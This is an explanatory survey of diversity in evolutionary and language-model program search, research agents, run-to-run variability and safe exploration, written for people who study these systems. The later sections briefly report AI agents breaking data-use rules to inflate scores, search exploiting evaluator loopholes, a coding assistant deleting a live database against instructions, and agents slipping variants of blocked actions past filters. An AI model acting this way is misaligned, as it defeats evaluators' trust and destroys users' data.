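A program can keep many different candidates throughout a search and build new ones from any of them, instead of drawing varied candidates once and choosing among them. This helps when no small change improves the current best candidate and finding a better one means first building on candidates that score worse. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where the set of candidates is called a population. The program changes some candidates at random (mutation), combines others (crossover) and selects which ones to build on next, normally by fitness, a score for progress towards the goal.

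### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the selection step. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate x by how far its behaviour is from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_i is the ith nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. A candidate enters the archive if its score is above a threshold. The program uses success at the task only as a stopping condition.

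Suppose a robot's behaviour is defined as where it stops in a corridor, earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres, and k is 3. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 0.83. One that stops at 7 metres is 3, 4 and 5 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 4. The program builds on the second robot, regardless of where the goal is. Novelty is the only criterion here, whereas a novelty bonus in reinforcement learning usually supplements the task reward.

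Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had a small neural network that received distances to the walls and the direction of the goal. Goal-based search selected robots that ended closer to the goal, while novelty search selected those that ended far from where other robots had ended. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal to reach it. The table shows how many searches found a network that solved each maze.

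| Selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for goal-based search. Novelty search also did better in later tests in other mazes. In the two hardest mazes of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded in 85 of 100 searches in one and 48 of 100 in the other, while goal-based search never succeeded in either.

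Novelty search works here because many different networks produce the same few behaviours. A robot can't end up inside a wall, and once others have reached all the easy places, it can reach a new one only by navigating better. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze to see what would happen without this limit. Robots could then end somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 attempts. Goal-based search solved it in 2 of 100.

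### MAP-Elites

An algorithm called MAP-Elites combines novelty with performance. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a search for the best solution of each kind:

1. The user chooses a performance score and a few descriptors, which are measurable features such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals gives a grid of cells.
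2. The program creates some random candidates, measures their scores and descriptors, and puts each in its cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy's score and descriptors to find the cell where the copy belongs.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already there, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy. It then returns to step 3.

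For example, a search for a fast sorting program could use two descriptors, length (short or long) and memory use (low or high), so the grid has four cells. The score is speed out of 100.

| Program | Made from | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random start | Short, low memory | 40 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | Random start | Long, high memory | 70 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | B | Long, high memory | 65 | Discarded, since B scores 70 |
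| D | B | Long, low memory | 30 | Fills an empty cell |
| E | A | Short, low memory | 55 | Replaces A |
| F | D | Long, low memory | 85 | Replaces D |

MAP-Elites kept D, which scored far below B, because it was the only long program with low memory use. A search that kept only the best program would have discarded D and so could not have made F from it. The cell for short programs with high memory use is still empty, either because no such program exists or because the search has not found one.

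Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites also tends to find a better single solution than standard methods do, because a candidate that is mediocre in one cell can be a good starting point for another. They called their experiments preliminary and planned to redo them.

### What counts as different

The descriptors determine which kinds of variety the program preserves and how many cells there are. With ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million, which is more than most searches could fill.

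Lehman and Stanley tested several ways of describing a robot's behaviour in the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times instead of once hardly affected the results. Describing its final position only by its square on a 4 × 4 grid made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. When the description was the robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 attempts. Two robots at the same distance can be in different parts of the maze, so the search treated a useful new position as a repeat of a dead end.

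Programs are harder to describe than positions. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better document-retrieval algorithms, uses code length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Both are easy to compute, but renaming every variable changes the edit distance without changing the algorithm. Two entirely different algorithms can also land in the same cell, and the system then discards one of them. *ParEVO* (2026), which writes code that runs on many processors at once, instead aims for variety in data structures and in how the processors coordinate. These features are more closely related to a program's speed, but someone has to know in advance that they matter.

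### Program search with language models

Random changes to computer code nearly always break it, which long limited evolutionary search over programs. A language model can make changes that are more likely to work. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and others published in *Nature* in January 2024, and AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and others described in June 2025, both rely on this. The basic loop has four steps:

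1. The search program picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, often with a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model reads them and writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs the new program and scores it.
4. The search program stores the result and starts again.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) contrasts these edits with the random mutations of classical evolution, because the model reasons about the parent's algorithm before making a targeted change. Such edits can produce valuable results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

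If the search always picked the highest-scoring parent, the database would soon fill with close relatives of one program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, use islands to prevent this. An island is a population that evolves on its own, except that top programs occasionally migrate to another island, so an early success on one island can't immediately take over the others. AlphaEvolve's developers say MAP-Elites also inspired their database but, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes, they give no further details. OpenEvolve gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid.

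Later systems vary this method. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) spreads up to 25 programs over five islands. As the parent, it picks an island's best program with probability 0.7 and another program with probability 0.3. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) first picks an island at random, then shows the model a parent along with some top programs and some random ones from the archive. *TurboEvolve* (2026) uses verbalized sampling to get several different rewrites from each request. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has an agent that can run its own experiments before submitting a program. The agent sees its island's grid, which divides each descriptor into ten intervals, and sometimes the best programs from neighbouring islands.

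An archive can only store candidates that the model generates. *Novelty Nets*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that a search outside the model spends nearly all its computing time on generation, so most of that time is wasted if the model keeps producing similar candidates. The essay proposes a small network that memorises earlier outputs and steers the model away from them during generation, but it reports no experiment.

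### What the automatic grader contributes

The evaluator lets a search benefit from a model that is usually wrong. If one rewrite in 500 improves on its parent, then 5,000 rewrites contain about ten improvements, and the evaluator finds them without anyone reading the other 4,990. Exploration also wastes little, since a nonsensical program fails its test and uses only the time needed to run it.

A varied archive also depends on reliable scores. MAP-Elites replaces a program only with a higher-scoring one from the same cell, so without them it would fill the grid with programs that are different but bad. These systems therefore work best on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as packing circles into a square or making code run faster. Even then, the search selects for whatever the evaluator measures, so it can favor programs that exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

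### Removing the diversity mechanism

Since these systems combine many parts, their successes do not show whether the varied population helps. Two studies attribute much of the gain to it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with a simple rule that admits a new program if it beats the worst one in the population, and concluded that MAP-Elites was clearly necessary for surpassing AlphaEvolve's results. The best version divided the descriptor space into irregular regions instead of a regular grid. *ParEVO* reports that its full system produced working parallel programs where simpler versions failed. But the full system also used a model fine-tuned for this kind of code, so the improvement can't be attributed to the varied population alone.

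The largest test, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent benefit. It compared 30 search methods on three mathematical problems, using four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Every method had the same number of model outputs for a given model and problem, and the experiments used more than 3.1 million outputs in total. The baseline always prompted the model to improve the best program so far, generating 16 new versions in each of 100 rounds for the smaller models.

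Gupta and colleagues then added OpenEvolve's components one at a time. For each method, they estimated how often the best of five searches would beat the best of five baseline searches on at least seven of the 12 combinations of model and problem.

| Search method | Chance of beating the baseline on most combinations |
|---|---|
| Best program as parent 80% of the time, random earlier program 20% | 91.4% |
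| Full OpenEvolve recipe, with MAP-Elites and islands | 3.3% |

The better method is close to epsilon-greedy choice and starts about 20% of rounds from a random old program. However, in a test of 30 methods, some will look good by luck, and the method's advantage was not statistically significant after a correction for this. Luck may also explain part of OpenEvolve's low figure. The full recipe did well with one model on one problem, which was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. In other cases, it often did worse than simpler versions.

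This result doesn't rule out a benefit from varied populations in longer searches. If a search has 1,600 outputs and five islands, each island gets only 320, which may be too few to develop a good program. Gupta and colleagues also changed the balance between the number of rounds and the number of versions per round as they built up to the full recipe, so the recipe's poor result does not measure the effect of the grid and islands alone. But they note that *CodeEvolve* and several similar studies used only three searches per method, which makes a lucky result easy to mistake for an improvement. They also cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple methods matched sophisticated ones, and performance depended mainly on the prompt and on how researchers defined the range of possible programs.

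Varying the search method itself produced a more consistent gain. Gupta and colleagues started 12 searches with different methods and stopped the weaker ones at each checkpoint, leaving five for the second quarter, two for the third and one for the last. This was equivalent in total to five full searches. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline searches and 84.54% for five different methods that all ran to the end. Most of the small advantage therefore came from using early scores to decide which searches to continue.

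### Meta's study of AI research agents

The largest study of varied ideas in agents that do machine-learning research is Meta's *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025). It used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each competition, an agent receives a dataset and has 24 hours to write and train a model that makes accurate predictions. The agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

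The agents search a tree of possible solutions. They begin with up to five draft ideas, then fix errors in them and improve the promising ones. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, which introduced some of these agents, raised the medal rate on 22 of the competitions from 39.6% to 47.7% by combining a better search rule with better instructions for changing solutions.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues analysed 11,000 runs by agents built on six language models. The runs produced about 1.2 million solutions and took 264,000 GPU hours. To measure variety, the researchers recorded which type of model the agent proposed to train in each initial idea, such as a decision tree or a transformer, and calculated the entropy of the distribution. An agent that divided its ideas equally among four types would have an entropy of 2 bits.

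Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals, but this doesn't show that variety was the cause. The agents fell into two groups according to their language model. Those built on o3 and the two gpt-oss models won more medals and proposed an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five ideas. Those built on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM averaged 2.8. The first three language models may be better at both proposing ideas and writing code.

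The framework around the language model also affected variety. When two frameworks both used o3, decision trees and convolutional networks (common in image recognition) made up 70% of one framework's initial ideas, while the four most common types of model made up 68% of the other's.

### The experiment that reduced variety

To test for cause and effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of two agents built on DeepSeek-R1. The normal prompts encouraged variety by showing the agent a list of its earlier ideas, telling it to vary its approach, and asking for one simple idea, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. The changed prompts dropped the last two instructions and asked for ideas similar to those on the list.

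Each version attempted each of 22 competitions ten times. The change reduced variety. The changed agents used at most two types of model in their first five ideas on 70% of the tasks, compared with 40% for the normal agents.

| Agent | Change in medal rate | Runs with a valid entry, normal → less varied |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | −6.9 points | 98% → 92% |
| Tree search | −8.4 points | 98% → 90% |

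With 220 runs per version, these drops mean about 15 and 18 fewer medals. Performance also fell on every other measure the researchers used, including the agents' average rank against human entrants.

About half of the drop in medals came from two competitions in rewriting English and Russian text in a standard form. The less varied agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches they could get to work.

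Variety therefore seems to have helped partly by protecting against failed implementations. For example, if an agent has a 60% chance of being able to implement any given approach, it has a 60% chance of submitting anything when all five of its ideas depend on the same approach, but a 99% chance when it has five unrelated approaches. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at coding, though they suggest that variety may then matter more for finding the best approach.

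### What else the changed prompt could have altered

Audran-Reiss and colleagues accept that the new prompt may have had effects besides reducing variety. It also dropped the request for a simple first idea, which is one likely cause of such effects. A simple solution is easier to finish, so an agent that always starts with one nearly always has something to submit. Losing this fallback could have caused some of the missing entries, even if the agent's ideas had stayed as varied as before.

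The changed prompt stopped encouraging variety and also told agents to stay close to earlier ideas, which may have kept them on an approach that had already failed. The experiment thus shows that discouraging variety is harmful, but not that asking for more variety than an agent produces by default would help. A third version of the prompt, with neither instruction, would have helped separate the two effects.

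In a different test, described in the study's appendix, the researchers removed all three encouragements from the greedy agent and ran it at temperatures above and below the recommended 0.6. Temperature made no difference to the medal rate. Of the other measures, only a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons between agents improved significantly at higher temperatures. The researchers suspect that temperature also affects how well the agent writes code, which could hide any benefit from more varied ideas.

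A cleaner experiment would use separate models to propose and implement ideas, and change only the proposer. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) separates the roles this way on MLE-bench and finds that reinforcement learning improved the proposer. But the proposer was trained to produce better ideas, so the effect of variety alone remains unclear.

### Groups of agents that converge

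Agents in a group often share a language model and influence one another, so their ideas can become more alike. This can happen even when developers give the agents different roles to get more varied ideas than one agent would produce.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from five methods, each used with five language models. One method asked a model for an idea directly. The others had agents criticise and revise their ideas, discuss them in a group or enter them in tournaments. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different language models were 0.570 apart, so switching models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

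Every method asked for novelty, but this had little effect on how varied the ideas were. Agent Laboratory, in which agents discuss proposals in different roles, told the agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the most alike of the five methods, at 0.541, although they were the farthest from the papers the agents had started with. The instruction seems to have moved the ideas in a similar direction. Part of the gap between AI and human work may reflect writing style, since models tend to phrase different ideas in similar ways.

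How the agents interact makes a larger difference. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which agreed with experts' judgments in 87% of comparisons.

Leaderless groups of junior researchers had the highest diversity score, 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65, although an AI judge rated their proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Groups led by a senior expert were almost as uniform as groups with no roles. When all members were equals, senior agents produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so the loss of variety came from combining expertise with a hierarchy or fixed roles, not from expertise alone.

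Adding agents increased variety very little. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, an increase of only about 6%.

Chen, Tong and colleagues found two arrangements that reduced the convergence:

- The agents write down their own ideas before they see anyone else's. This gave the most variety at the start of the discussion.
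- The agents work in subgroups for part of the discussion. Variety rose again midway, and the agents continued to criticise one another's ideas in the later rounds.

Subgroups resemble the islands in program search because both delay the spread of one idea to everyone. How well the arrangements work depends on the model. Subgroups reduced variety with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, though that comparison also involved different roles. GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement, but some arrangements widened it slightly. All the proposals concerned AI research, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

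### Whether varied ideas survive being carried out

An unusual proposal is useful only if it works. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, surveyed automated research up to June 2026 and concluded that generated ideas often become weaker once someone implements them. Program search avoids much of this problem because the evaluator tests every candidate, but a group that produces written proposals may not test them until the end.

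In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared several systems that propose research ideas, then tested ideas by having the same agent carry them out. Their own system, CAR, builds a network of concepts from published papers. A language model then develops an idea over several rounds using four operations, such as linking two unconnected concepts or transferring a relationship by analogy. The table shows AI judges' ratings out of 10 for ideas from GPT-5.4 on 40 topics. The first column shows ratings for how much a system's ideas on the same topic differed from one another.

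| System | Variety | Novelty of method | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.15 | 5.36 | 4.38 |
| Research Ideation Agent | 7.97 | 6.88 | 4.37 |
| The AI Scientist | 6.19 | 5.81 | 7.90 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 7.11 | 6.23 | 6.02 |
| CAR | 8.28 | 6.63 | 4.97 |

The two systems with the most varied ideas, CAR and the Research Ideation Agent, received low ratings for feasibility. But when an agent implemented the ideas, CAR's won a larger share of pairwise comparisons than those of any other AI system tested, on both machine-learning and biomedical tasks. The agent's results also changed when it implemented separately formed ideas instead of its own, so the results depended on the ideas as well as on the agent's coding ability.

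These execution tests are small, with eight machine-learning tasks and nine usable biomedical ones. They also compare whole systems, and CAR differs from the others in how it reads the literature and revises ideas as well as in how varied its ideas are. When Yu, Zou and colleagues removed or altered parts of CAR, the four creative operations did not consistently improve quality over letting the model revise its ideas freely. The operations did leave a record of how each idea developed, which makes it easier to check where an unusual proposal came from.

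## Unpredictable behaviour and harm from exploration

A small random difference early in an agent's run can affect every later step, because the agent acts on what it writes and each action changes what it sees next. When a chatbot samples an odd word, the result is usually only one odd sentence.

### How small differences grow

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to fix the same issue in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the first run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the second with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and the second searched a whole directory, so they got different results. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second fixed the issue.

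Both runs used a temperature of zero, where tiny numerical differences in the computation can still change which token has the highest probability. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero only delayed the first difference between two runs, from a median position of token 5 to token 56.

The longer two runs last, the more chances they have to diverge. If each step has a 2% chance of making them diverge, the chance that they have done so is 18% after 10 steps and 64% after 50. Many differences don't matter, since two runs can word a thought differently but make the same edit, and a failed test can lead an agent to correct a mistake. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to increase on longer tasks but leave testing this to future work.

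### Average success and consistency

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on independent tries succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62, while pass@2 is 0.98.

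The 0.9⁸ calculation applies to a single task, not to a benchmark average. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured where real agents fall between these two extremes. They gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the resulting database records.

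| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of them. Its successes are therefore concentrated in tasks that it almost always gets right. Kimi-K3's average is only nine percentage points lower, but a company could rely on it for far fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, and on about 78% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

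AI agents' consistency has improved slowly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 0 for a task that an agent solves half the time, 0.64 at 90%, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Even the newest models had only modest scores. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. The test covered only two benchmarks, one of which had 26 tasks.

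### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, software framework and temperature ten times each on 500 coding issues, 60,000 runs in all. Each combination's best and worst scores on the full set of issues differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which used a different test with three repeats, found standard deviations of only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the two models' ranking stayed the same.

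An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary widely between runs. If an agent solves each of 500 tasks half the time, the standard deviation of its overall score is only 2.2 points, although nobody can predict the result of any one task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Each of six combinations of agent and model made 52 attempts. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. When two combinations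 were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, for example by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a developer who makes 20 attempts has a 48% chance of getting at least one rule-breaking run, and keeping the highest score would usually select it. Best-of-N selection can lead to reward hacking in the same way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided selecting rule-breaking runs by rejecting them before comparing scores. The best compliant result of three attempts still typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt.

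### Temperature, seeds and refusals

For many current models, moderate changes in temperature hardly affect accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions and found that the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points between temperatures of 0 and 1. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents and found that a temperature of 0 was the most accurate in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A model's accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

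Some models are much more fragile than others at high temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on a hard exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. The losses came from answers that ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Cutting off unlikely tokens mainly helped the fragile models. Where accuracy was already stable, it was no better than plain sampling.

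The network's design could also matter. A sparse model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, while a dense model uses all its parameters. A small change in the text might send a sparse model's tokens through different sub-networks and so amplify the effect of random sampling. Grover (2025) tested this in *Reliability Under Randomness* on 240 arithmetic problems, asking for only the final number.

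| Model | Type | Accuracy at temperature 0 → 1 | Answers in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Sparse, no instruction training | 5.8% → 3.8% | 0% → about 1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse, instruction-trained | 30.4% → 30.3% | 58.8% → 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, instruction-trained | 11.7% → 12.1% | 100% → 100% |

Mixtral's results suggest that a sparse design does not by itself make a model sensitive to temperature. Grover attributes the stability of the other two models to instruction training, but the test included no dense model without such training. OLMoE's decline was also only about five problems out of 240.

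Instruction-following barely changed in that test, but temperature may have a larger effect when instructions are complex. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperature affected how well four models followed such instructions, with the best results at middle settings.

Models refuse harmful requests less consistently at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 combinations for 18–28% of the requests. When only the seed changed, the label changed for 5–12% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 13–24% at a temperature of 1.

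Some of these changes are errors by the judge. When Larsen examined one model more closely, requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, so much of the variation seems to come from cases where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Higher temperatures did not make the models more compliant on average. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, though Larsen suspects some answers were too incoherent to count as compliance.

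### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If an agent does something harmful with probability p in each independent use, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number of occurrences is np. For an act with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests is about 10%. A developer would therefore miss it nine times out of ten, then release an agent that is expected to do it 100 times in a million uses. A 95% chance of seeing it even once takes about 30,000 tests.

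Testing only a model's most likely answer makes such behaviour even harder to detect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

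### Forecasting rare behaviour

Angell and colleagues also show how to estimate these probabilities with far fewer samples, using a method called importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that shows the harmful behaviour more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the altered copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from n samples is

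(1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum includes only the harmful answers. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the copy gives it about 50 times, and each occurrence has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

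The altered copy may fail in different ways from the original. If the original had two equally likely kinds of failure and the copy almost never produced one of them, the estimate would usually be half the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem, which it calls under-coverage. The methods are still immature. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and fine-tuning a model on them.

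A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the test results. For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The logarithm has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in n. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.046, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 0.13.

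Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 requests, made from 900 test requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider set of forecasts for the riskiest request, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. The method relies on real requests resembling the test requests, so it would not account for a user who keeps adapting a request until it works. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate.

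### When the trial itself does the harm

These forecasts concern an agent that has finished training, but an agent that learns by trial and error can also cause harm while it learns. It cannot safely discover that a command deletes a customer database by running it on the only copy. A novelty bonus makes this worse because it rewards actions the agent has never tried, including destructive ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The case illustrates how much harm one action can do, but it is not evidence that exploration was the cause.

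Research on safe exploration usually starts from a constrained objective:

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward of a run, C is its total cost (such as damage to equipment) and d is the limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) stresses that every policy the agent uses on the way must be safe, not only the final one. This is much harder to ensure. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), it typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

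In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep a set of models of how the environment might respond, all plausible given the data so far. The agent may use only policies that keep expected harm within a set limit under every model. For example, if a fast turn avoids the obstacles in four models of a car but hits one in the fifth, the agent has to drive more slowly until it has enough data to rule out the fifth model. They prove that, with high probability, this keeps expected harm within the limit throughout learning. The proof assumes a roughly correct initial model and at least one policy known to be safe, which would be hard to supply for an agent that works with email and company databases.

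Even when the guarantee holds, it limits the average cost across runs, not the cost of each run. Suppose the limit is 1, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 99.9% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, so it satisfies the constraint, but the chance of at least one high-cost run in 1,000 is 63%. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore also aims to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally a very high one.

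A stricter rule could limit the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. A limit of 10 would exclude the policy above, whose worst 1% of runs average 100, and allow a policy that always costs 1. It would still allow individual runs to cost more than 10. Protecting every run requires a hard limit at every step, and the designer has to know in advance which situations to forbid.

### Sandboxes, filters and random plans

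A sandbox is an isolated copy of the environment where an agent's actions have no outside effects, so the agent can explore freely and the developer can discard the results. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents need both isolation, so that alternative attempts don't interfere with one another, and recovery, so that someone can undo unwanted changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves checkpoints that the agent can choose to return to, restoring its context and the controlled environment together.

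In two small test environments, *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures with rollback than with ordinary trial-and-error learning. But rollback cannot recall an email that has left the sandbox. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those it can't repair at all. It points out that a better model or prompt does not make an action easier to undo. Developers have to change the tools or leave irreversible steps until the end.

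An action filter lets the agent work in the real environment but checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. If the agent gives up when blocked, a filter that stops 99% of harmful actions would reduce 100 incidents in a million uses to one. Exploration weakens the filter because the agent may try other versions of a blocked action. If it tries ten versions and the filter judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. A filter also has trouble with actions that are harmful only in context. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, and some of those changes affected the wrong record. A filter that only checks whether a command is allowed would not block such changes.

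A third option is to allow randomness in planning but not in execution. The agent drafts several varied plans, a person or program chooses one, and the agent carries it out at a low temperature, as Google's design agent did when it drew a theme before writing code. A reviewer can then see irreversible steps before the agent takes them. This works best when the agent can foresee what the task will involve. If an unexpected error forces it to improvise, nobody will have reviewed its new steps. Execution is also not fully repeatable, even at a temperature of zero.

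A sandbox is the best place for wide exploration if it copies the real environment closely enough. For actions that must affect the outside world, a reviewed plan limits what the agent intends to do, and a filter can catch some departures from that plan.

### Repeatable failures and identical copies

Removing the randomness altogether makes behaviour more repeatable but not better. On the expense task in *SaaS-Bench*, a model called Doubao got the same poor score, 0.10, in all three runs. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can consistently pursue goals that conflict with the user's. Less randomness can even reduce performance. With the same framework, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of coding issues at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero.

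Repeatable answers can also make a model seem safer in testing than it is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that checking a single deterministic answer understates the risk of a model that users will run with random sampling. Testing and deploying the model with the same deterministic settings avoids that mismatch, but small changes in the wording of a request can still change the answer.

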